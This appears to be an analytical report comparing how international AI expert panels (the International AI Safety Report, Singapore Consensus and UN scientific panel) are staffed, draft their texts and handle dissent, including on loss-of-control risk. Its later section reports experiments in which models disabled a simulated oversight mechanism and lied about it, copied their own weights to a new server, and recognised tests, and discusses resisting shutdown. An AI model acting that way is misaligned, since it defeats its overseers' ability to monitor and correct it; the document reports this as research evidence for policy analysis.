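The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres says that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates independently. He then submitted 40 names to the General Assembly. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women, with "due consideration" to nominations by member states. No more than two members could share a nationality.

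The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Members must disclose their interests. They write the report themselves, UN staff support them without directing the scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval. A member therefore has much more say over the text than a government's nominee to Bengio's panel.

According to CTV News, the panel has members from industry, including Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a Microsoft researcher. It also has members from outside computer science, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online.

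Member states normally approve such lists without a vote, but this time the United States asked for one. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Within one month, the United States had declined to back one scientific assessment and voted against appointing the people who would write another. This time it gave a reason, which concerned the UN's powers and not the science.

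The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so members could not reject individual names. Ukraine abstained on all 40 because it had what it called serious reservations about the expert nominated by Russia, citing links to Russian institutions that included a state-owned bank. This kind of process favours candidates who are distinguished in their field and unlikely to lead members to reject the whole list. It also distributes seats by nationality rather than by where people work. Hoda Heidari, who holds the seat for Iran, was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she wrote for the first safety report.

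### The same people in several places

Only Bengio has a role in all three projects. Several others have two.

| Person | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, all editions | Committee, 2025 and 2026 | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser, all editions | Committee, 2025 and 2026 | None |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser, all editions | Committee, 2025 and 2026 | None |
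| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser, all editions | Committee, 2026 | None |
| Stephen Casper | Writer, all editions | Writing coordinator 2025, lead writer 2026 | None |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead 2024 and 2025, adviser to the chair for 2026 | Writing coordinator 2025, lead writer 2026 | None |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer, all editions | Participant 2025, writing coordinator 2026 | None |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 | None | Member |
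| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser, all editions | None | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee, 2024 and 2025 | None | Member |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2024 and 2025 | None | Member |
| Leslie Teo | None | Contributor, 2026 | Member |

Among the chair, writers and advisers of the 2026 safety report alone, ten people also worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including Stephen Clare, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, three of the five people who led the report's writing or its chapters. The overlap is partly deliberate, since Casper and Mindermann present their Singapore agenda as a complement to the report. Where the two documents agree, some of the agreement comes from people repeating views from their own earlier work.

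The UN panel overlaps less with the safety report. Five of its 40 members have worked on an edition of the report, including Bengio, who chairs both. The two are also linked through staff, as Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the safety report's panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

Some of the same experts also advise regulators. Members of the European Commission's scientific panel of independent experts proposed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Both took part in the 2025 Singapore meeting, and Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed the 2026 safety report. Few people know this field well, so some overlap is unavoidable.

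### Who is missing

The loudest complaint is about the representation of developing countries. In the General Assembly debate, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for them to be fairly included in shaping how AI is governed. Iran said their voice must be heard, while Mexico praised the new panel's balance. There is evidence for both views. Eight members of the UN panel come from African countries, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to nominate anyone for the safety report. Panel members also need time and standing, and experts gain some of that standing through institutions in richer countries. Three of the UN panel's members are research partners of a programme run by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry, according to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new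 expert panel*.

In the foreword to the interim version, Bengio conceded that there were "no doubt perspectives and evidence" his team had failed to capture. Participation has since widened, but mostly among reviewers, who have the least power. The interim version acknowledged comments from five organisations, all based in the UK. The 2025 edition had 19 civil society reviewers and the 2026 edition had 30, among them the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. Bengio also points to a division of labour, in which the safety report covers risks at the frontier and the UN panel covers the wider effects on society.

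In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind the conference, accept that early-stage research should take account of Southeast Asia's needs. They point to work outside the Consensus, such as a challenge in which experts from countries including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam tested AI models for regional languages and values. This work addresses concerns about whom the technology serves more than concerns about who sets the research agenda.

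Social scientists are present in all these projects, but more often as advisers than as authors. The safety report's senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts. People who bear the harms are less well represented. The 2026 report assesses what AI may do to jobs, yet its 30 civil society reviewers include no trade union. The organisers could reply that they summarise published research, which includes studies of workers. That is a fair defence of how they wrote the chapter on jobs, but a weaker one of how they chose the chapters. Bengio says his team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", so the people consulted helped decide which harms the report would cover.

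## How the texts are drafted and what happens to dissent

An expert who joins one of these projects will eventually disagree with a sentence in the draft. She may persuade the writers to change it, accept vaguer wording, put her objection on record, or keep her name off the document. The drafting procedure determines which of these she can do and whether readers learn that she objected.

### The safety report: the chair decides

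For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a process without votes. Outside specialists comment on the writers' early drafts, and then the nominees and other reviewers see a combined text. The chair is ultimately responsible for the result.

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, if a nominee still objects, the chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus. If the panel meets and cannot reach one, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted. The interim report describes this option only for nominees, so a writer who lost an argument with the chair would presumably have to accept the result or leave.

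The chair can also publish views that the other contributors have not agreed to. Work on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of any earlier model. Bengio, the chair, left the text unchanged but added a first-person note warning that AI had gained abilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He also included himself among those who had recently thought a key reasoning test was out of reach.

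The UK government states that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content of that edition. This is true if it means that no company or ministry could insist on a change. But 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the draft, and the writers included feedback "where needed", so company comments probably affected some of the wording. Bengio had excluded the private sector from the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. Readers cannot tell which comments changed the final text and which the writers rejected.

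### One named reservation

Near the end of the interim report of May 2024, Bengio's team included a short section called "Differing views", with two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. In one, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was excessively negative. He granted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever people did, which could weaken its effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democratic processes. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

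Seoighe was one of 32 nominees, and the contributors declared collectively that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". His notes may reflect more than one person's opinion, since he described his role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025).

The notes had at most a limited effect. The edition that the UK government published in January 2025 opens by saying that AI helps people and organisations be more effective in most applications, most of the time. The interim version did not open with this reassurance, which may have been added in response to Seoighe's complaint about tone. Neither the 2025 edition nor the 2026 one has a chapter on human rights assessments.

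Neither later edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents, perhaps because no nominee still had an objection or none wanted their name beside one. This is a loss for readers, because a named note can express objections that the usual wording cannot. The UK government said that the interim report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", and the report did so mostly by attributing views to unnamed experts. On the pace of progress, for example, some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. That wording works for a disagreement about a forecast, even though it gives no numbers, but not for Seoighe's complaint about the emphasis of the whole document.

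### Singapore: comments on an existing agenda

To draft the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann updated the 2025 version with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas. They sent the draft to the steering committee and all conference attendees. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several rounds of changes. The aim was to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

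Casper and Mindermann's account of the process does not mention a vote, a threshold of support, or a way to record remaining objections. Participants could ask for an important topic to be added, but it was harder to remove one they considered a waste of money, since it was already in the draft and other participants had probably proposed it. A research agenda can accommodate more people by growing longer, but then it gives funders less help in choosing. Casper and Mindermann partly avoid this problem by singling out three priorities as critical in light of the past year: misuse, open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight.

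They also avoid arguments over definitions. In a note to their glossary, they explain that its definitions, including that of artificial general intelligence, cover only how the document uses the terms, not how others should. People who disagree about what the term ought to mean can therefore accept the same text.

Disagreement about a forecast is harder to accommodate. Casper and Mindermann report a "broad expectation in the scientific community" that cyberattack abilities like those of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview will spread and could cause disruption within months. They do not say how many scientists expect this. A contributor who doubted the timing would still appear in the list of names at the front, with no note of the disagreement.

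### The UN panel: "broad consensus"

According to the United Nations, the UN panel's members wrote the preliminary report in the three months after their first meeting in March 2026, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Three staff members of the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the text. They answered to the panel on its content and to the university on administrative matters. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the preliminary report is out, whereas Bengio's team collects most outside comments before publication.

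The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The disclaimer does not specify how broad the agreement had to be, so a sentence might have had the support of 39 members or of 25. It also does not specify who decided when members could not agree on the wording.

In May 2025, before the General Assembly created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different design, with notes of dissenting opinions and an advisory council that could amend the report's language to encourage political support. Each amendment would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the council's members. The council would have sought consensus on the final report and, failing that, held a two-thirds vote. The UN did not give any such body a veto, and the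 panel says it had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore could not weaken the findings, but they did not have to accept them.

### Signing or staying away

The procedure for a signed statement is simpler, since people who disagree do not sign. A name on an IDAIS statement is better evidence of that person's views than a name on a contributor list. But signatories endorse the text as a whole, and someone may accept a sentence they disagree with for the sake of the rest.

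Readers can infer much less from a missing name, because the person may have disagreed, been ill, worked for an employer that forbids signing, or never received an invitation. The absence of the United States from the 2026 International AI Safety Report is just as hard to interpret.

### What the climate panel does differently

In 2024, the UK government said the principles for the safety report drew on best practice in initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). However, the report does not use the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which government delegates approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus. IPCC scientists draft this summary after writing long chapters, and they are in the room while delegates review it. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, but delegates can hold up a sentence until the others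 drop or soften it.

Governments that have approved every line of a text find it difficult to disown the findings later, but they can also remove what embarrasses them. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation for the IPCC's 2014 report, complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. The chapter itself was not cut, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary. With AI, the United States and China would both have reason to delete sentences about their own companies. The AI panels were probably right to avoid line-by-line approval, even though they have less political backing without it.

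AI consensus statements could borrow the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty. IPCC authors rate their *confidence* in a finding on a five-point scale from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. They can also attach a *likelihood*, using words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. The UN panel's summary says the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both accept "may". Using the IPCC's terms would reveal their disagreement, and the text would have to reflect it in some way.

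Calibrated terms show that experts disagree but not why, so dissenters also need space to argue their case. In 1909, four members of a British royal commission on poverty rejected the majority's conclusions and published a minority report, written largely by the social reformer Beatrice Webb. Readers could compare the two arguments. Minority reports suit a few large disagreements better than many small ones, since a 40-member panel with a dozen disputes could end up with a dozen appendices. They can also give one person's view the same prominence as a view held by half the group, unless the dissenters say how many they are.

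The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 began as a list of proposals that researchers and others discussed and revised at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California. The organisers then surveyed the attendees and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. Readers therefore know what level of support "consensus" meant, but not which proposals narrowly missed it.

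| Procedure | Who settles the wording | What a dissenter can do | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with the writers | Nominees may have their views noted | One nominee's views in 2024, otherwise "some experts" |
| Singapore Consensus | Lead writers, after rounds of comments | Comment on drafts | That the writers found broad agreement |
| UN panel | The members, by an unpublished rule | Argue within the panel | That members agree broadly but perhaps not on every point |
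| Signed statement | Those who sign | Not sign | Who signed |
| IPCC summary | Government delegates and scientists, by consensus | Hold up a sentence | The agreed text, with confidence ratings |
| Asilomar principles | Attendees, by survey | Vote against a principle | That at least 90% supported each one |

### When the group's text is nobody's view

Even if every drafter is consistent, the text they agree on may not be. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version of this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose three drafters vote on three sentences:

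- *p*: AI agents can already evade their developers' monitoring.
- *If p then q*: If they can, preventing serious harm requires third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people who do not work for the developer.
- *q*: Preventing serious harm requires third-party evaluation.

Drafter A accepts all three sentences. Drafter B agrees that agents can evade monitoring but thinks strict limits on what they can access would be enough, so B rejects the second and third. Drafter C thinks agents cannot yet evade monitoring. C accepts that third-party evaluation would be necessary if they could, but sees no other reason for it, so C rejects the first and third.

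| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafter B | Yes | No | No |
| Drafter C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each drafter's views are consistent, the majority votes produce a contradiction. The group votes two to one that agents can evade monitoring, two to one that third-party evaluation is necessary if they can, and two to one that it is not necessary.

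List and Pettit showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure accepts any consistent set of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and treats every sentence in the same way, it cannot guarantee a collective position that is consistent and takes a side on every sentence.

A higher threshold helps if the group is willing to leave some questions open. Take a 40-member panel that includes a sentence only if at least two-thirds of its members, or 27, accept it. At most 13 members can then reject any included sentence. If the panel included *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", at most 39 members could reject one or more of the three. At least one member would therefore have to accept all three, which no consistent person can do, so the panel cannot include them all. With four sentences that conflict only when taken together, the guarantee fails, because four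 groups of 13 are more than enough to cover the panel. In general, the share of members *t* who must accept each sentence has to satisfy

$$t > \frac{k-1}{k}$$

to rule out a contradiction among *k* sentences. The 90% rule used at Asilomar is safe for up to nine. A report of 200 pages contains thousands of sentences, so the only complete protection is for every member to accept every sentence. A signed statement comes close to this, if the signatories really do believe all of it.

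Voting on each amendment, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed for its advisory council, would carry some of this risk. The current projects apparently do not vote on individual sentences, and a lead writer who reads the whole text would notice a direct contradiction. But the lead writer must then decide which sentence to change, so the result will partly reflect their own judgment rather than the group's. The safety report's disclaimer, which allows for a text that nobody fully agrees with, would cover a position like that in the bottom row of the table.

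The greater danger may be that readers are misled. A panel that makes no recommendations may publish *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but leave out *q* because it sounds like advice. The published statements don't contradict each other, but a minister who reads both will reasonably conclude that third-party evaluation is necessary and that the panel's experts think so, when two of the three do not. The panel could prevent this by also asking its members about *q* and publishing the split.

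### The July 2026 criticism of the UN panel

A week after the UN panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They objected that the panel was supposed to document scientific disagreement but had presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They said a panel of 40 experts from many fields and regions should expect disagreement and show it to readers. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

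They quote the panel as saying that "no member endorses every point", but the actual disclaimer says that no member is *expected* to endorse every point. The misquotation implies that each of the 40 members rejects something in the report, though the panel's wording allows that every member endorses all of it. Their objection still holds, because readers cannot find out who disagreed, or about what. The panel's references do include conflicting studies, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years and a Goldman Sachs forecast of a 7% rise in global output. But a disagreement between published studies does not show how the panel's members divided.

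Tucker and colleagues also argue that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast the tasks that AI agents can complete are growing. The first example is stronger because developers often run the benchmark tests and publish the results themselves, while the growth estimate probably comes from METR, a non-profit research group whose work the panel cites.

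Another complaint is that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, as some of the panel's best-known members do in their own research, and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. This is debatable, since five of the eight main findings are about unequal access to AI, the conditions that make it useful, the information environment, and human rights. The complaint about method is stronger, because in its summary the panel says only that it focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, without explaining how it chose them.

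Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel claims full discretion, which partly answers this, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. It had less freedom over its timetable, because it had to finish in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the report does not include their declarations. The IPCC is no more open, because a committee reviews its authors' declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the approach of the European Medicines Agency, which publishes declarations in a searchable database.

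Their proposals include a published method for reaching conclusions, with a consensus threshold and rules for minority positions. They also want meeting summaries, records of deliberation, calibrated terms for uncertainty, and a committee on conflicts of interest. The panel does not appear to have published a reply. Two days before the criticism appeared, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) had praised the report's "unity and cohesion", the quality that Tucker and colleagues disliked. It counted it as an achievement that experts from different countries and disciplines had reached such a high degree of consensus so quickly.

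A panel's quick agreement is less impressive when nobody outside the panel knows what its members gave up to reach it. But if the panel publishes minutes with names, a member from a country that punishes dissent may speak less freely. The panel could protect such members by publishing each unresolved objection without names, along with the number of members who share it.

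## How the International AI Safety Report describes disagreement about loss of control

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree more openly about loss of control than about any other risk it covers. The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" compared with several other risks. Bengio's team holds no votes and has printed only one nominee's reservations, so readers learn about the dispute mainly from phrases such as "some experts". The team has reworded those phrases in each edition, so a minister who read only the latest one would form a different picture of who believes what than a minister who read an earlier one.

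### What changed from one edition to the next

In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), loss of control meant a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even after it becomes clear that they are causing harm. The January 2025 edition required systems to be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the February 2026 chapter on the subject, Bengio and colleagues changed that last condition to regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. Their executive summary still uses the 2025 wording, so a scenario can meet the chapter's definition but not the summary's. For example, if a rogue system had spread through a large cloud provider and the only remedy was to switch off the provider's data centres for a month, people would have a clear path to regaining control,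 but it would be extremely costly.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camps | Implausible; likely; low likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention because severe |
| Time frame for those views | None | The next several years | None |
| Today's systems | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk | "Broad consensus" that they lack the abilities | They lack the abilities but show early signs |
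| Why experts disagree | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood | Evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate | Different views of capabilities, propensities and deployment |
| Gradual loss through over-reliance | Part of the account, through pressure to delegate | Described, then set aside | A footnote |

The 2026 edition no longer has a separate camp for experts who think loss of control is likely. Its second camp finds such scenarios likely enough to merit attention, given their severity, which is close to the middle group's position in 2025. This description is also accurate for experts who think loss of control is likely, since they would agree that it merits attention, but it omits their stronger view.

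The middle camp's estimate had already changed, from "low" likelihood in 2024 to "modest" likelihood in 2025. The 2025 edition cites no sources for its three camps, so the change may reflect new opinions or only new wording. That edition does specify a period, the next several years. The 2026 edition does not, so an expert who puts the chance at nearly zero by 2030 and 30% by 2100 could belong to either of its camps.

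Earlier editions presented the claim about present systems as a point of expert agreement, but Bengio and colleagues now state it without mentioning agreement. They may have thought a well-supported claim did not need that support, or the agreement may have weakened. They also left out a conditional forecast. In 2025 they had written that if AI progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out systems gaining enough ability for loss of control within several years, and that otherwise this was unlikely. Readers could have checked that forecast against events, but the 2026 chapter says only that the timeline is uncertain.

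Statements about the evidence, by contrast, became firmer. In October 2025, the first of the team's two updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), stated that "some preliminary research" showed models detecting tests "under certain circumstances". Four months later the chapter stated that models regularly identify test prompts as tests. The October update did not revisit how likely experts think loss of control is. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describes the other update as covering risk management and technical safeguards.

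### Who "some experts" are

The 2025 International AI Safety Report names the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener as people who worried about loss of control. It also mentions a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction signed by several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2026 chapter still names the pioneers but does not mention the statement. It cites six publications for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible.

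Bengio, his scientific adviser Mindermann, and three of the report's senior advisers, Hinton, Yao and Zhang, co-wrote one of the six works, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). Another is by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who is also a senior adviser. The concerned "experts" therefore overlap heavily with the people who oversaw or advised on the text. A third work, by RAND researchers, is a weaker fit. The researchers could not show that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction in any of the scenarios they studied, but they could not rule it out either.

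The four works on the sceptical side are a more surprising selection. Two are a discourse analysis of AI hype and an article in a journal of medical ethics. The third, by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, is a survey of other people's scepticism. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The fourth examines popular arguments against existential risk and was co-written by Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the report's 2026 edition.

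None of the four is by a prominent machine-learning researcher arguing the sceptical case directly. LeCun is absent, as are Narayanan and Kapoor, although both worked on the edition. This may be partly unavoidable, because the report summarises published research, and people who consider a scenario far-fetched seldom write papers about it and give interviews instead. But a reader who followed the references would read the concerned experts' own arguments and learn about the sceptics' mostly from other people's descriptions.

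### Three factors and three disagreements

According to the 2026 chapter, experts disagree about future AI capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. These disagreements correspond to the chapter's three conditions for loss of control: ability, propensity and opportunity.

The 2025 edition listed only the first two as main factors. The detail on deployment comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025), which appeared weeks before the later edition's cut-off for evidence. Charlotte Stix was also one of that edition's writers. The chapter takes three features of an environment from the playbook. *Criticality* is the importance of the surrounding systems, such as an energy grid or a financial network. *Access* means the channels through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection.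 *Permissions* are what the system has authority to do, such as run code or move money.

This is a real improvement on a list of frightening abilities, because people can decide what access and permissions to grant. It also helps explain how estimates can end up so far apart. Let *c* be the probability that AI systems gain the necessary abilities within some period, *d* the probability that they would use them against human control if they had them, and *e* the probability that, given both, they operate somewhere that lets them succeed. Then

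$$P(\text{loss of control}) = c \times d \times e.$$

Suppose Ana puts the three probabilities at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and Ben puts them at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying them gives 27% for Ana and 0.3% for Ben. These results differ by a factor of 90, though none of the individual estimates differ by more than a factor of six.

Carla agrees with Ana about abilities and behaviour but trusts people to keep such systems away from sensitive places. She puts *e* at 0.01, so her answer is 0.45%, close to Ben's. A survey that asked only for the total would make Ben and Carla appear to agree. If companies gave agents wide access and both raised *e* to 0.6, Carla's estimate would rise to 27%, while Ben's would reach only 1.8%. Naming the three disagreements is more informative than saying that opinion varies, but Bengio and colleagues do not say how many experts disagree about each factor.

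The evidence for the first two factors comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In another, researchers presented a set of weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server. However, the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested could not reliably complete every step needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computers. A sceptic can reasonably answer that researchers set up these situations to see whether the behaviour could happen at all, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

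The chapter also shortens the list of relevant abilities, from ten in 2025 to seven. It drops general research, the development of other AI systems, and offensive hacking, although the text still mentions hacking as a way for a system to resist shutdown. Both lists are selective, so an omission doesn't mean the writers thought the ability was harmless.

The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the "active" kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. An expert who fears gradual dependence on AI but doubts that AI systems will undermine oversight would therefore count as a sceptic in that chapter. The 2025 edition also described the passive kind in some detail. People might delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to supervise, or stop checking because they trust the results, and competition could push companies and governments to delegate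 more than they would like. In 2026, a footnote refers readers to the chapter on human autonomy, which partly covers similar scenarios. That chapter reports that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. This is evidence about individual skills, but a government could lose control of its own decisions even if every official remained competent.

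### What the surveys found

Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys for their statement that experts disagree about loss of control, but report no figures from either.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the larger survey, conducted for the research project AI Impacts. In late 2023 the team wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. The median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5%. The median was also 5% among those asked about the next 100 years. A third group estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

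These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction in any way. Different people answered each question, and mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely. The averages, between 14% and 19%, were higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

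A phrase like "varies greatly" doesn't show how opinions are distributed, so readers tend to fill the gap with the best-known names. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public guesses that run from 0% for LeCun through about 50% for Hinton to almost 100% for Yampolskiy and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey considered catastrophe unlikely but far from negligible, whereas the list suggests two opposing camps with hardly anyone between them.

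Non-response may have skewed the results, since researchers who find the subject silly or alarming may be more or less likely to reply. A bigger problem is how much the answers depended on the question. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When they were asked about machines being able to fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Bengio's team could defend leaving out the numbers by arguing that they look more precise than they are.

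Field's survey was smaller, with 111 AI experts, and was designed to find out why experts disagree. One group of respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they cannot. Yet 78% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups disagreed more about what to expect from AI than about whether its risks deserve attention.

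Field also found that many experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The 2025 edition had set out mathematical versions of this argument, in which most goals are harder to achieve when an overseer might interfere. It also gave their main limitation, which is that some key models assume for simplicity that a system is equally likely to learn any of the goals consistent with its training. The 2026 chapter mentions only that a misaligned system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal.

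Some sceptics would probably worry more if they read more. But their scepticism may also explain why they haven't read more, because people who doubt that a field has a real subject do not study its vocabulary. Researchers who were already worried coined most of these terms, so a test of familiarity with the terms partly measures whether someone belongs to that group.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tested whether discussion would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. Half were experts concerned about AI, and half were sceptics, mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed,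 so the results show how far apart the two positions are, not how common each one is.

By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion had barely changed either figure. In the three-factor formula, experts who differed by a factor of about 5.5 on each term would reach this roughly 170-fold gap. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to one of these top questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

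The two groups were much closer about the long run. Over the next thousand years, sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore be about when the harm would occur. This is a reason the 2026 edition should have kept its time frame.

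FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) also covers timing, reporting on an expert panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. This was defined as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. These forecasts bear on only the first of the three factors.

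None of these studies included a question about loss of control exactly as the report defines it. The question on human inability to control AI comes closest, but it covers only cases that end in extinction or something similar. A loss of control could end less badly, so a consistent respondent would give a higher figure for loss of control in general. FRI had already worked with the report's team on forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2026 edition. The team could have asked FRI to collect forecasts of loss of control too, with a date and a definition, and printed the range beside the phrase "varies greatly".

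### How the 2026 chapter aged

Bengio and colleagues wrote in a heading of the 2026 chapter that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". They supported this with evidence that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They added that the length of tasks that agents could manage had doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

That measure comes from METR, which estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition states that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour, apparently using METR's stricter standard of 80% success. Comparing that half-hour with later 50% figures would greatly exaggerate progress.

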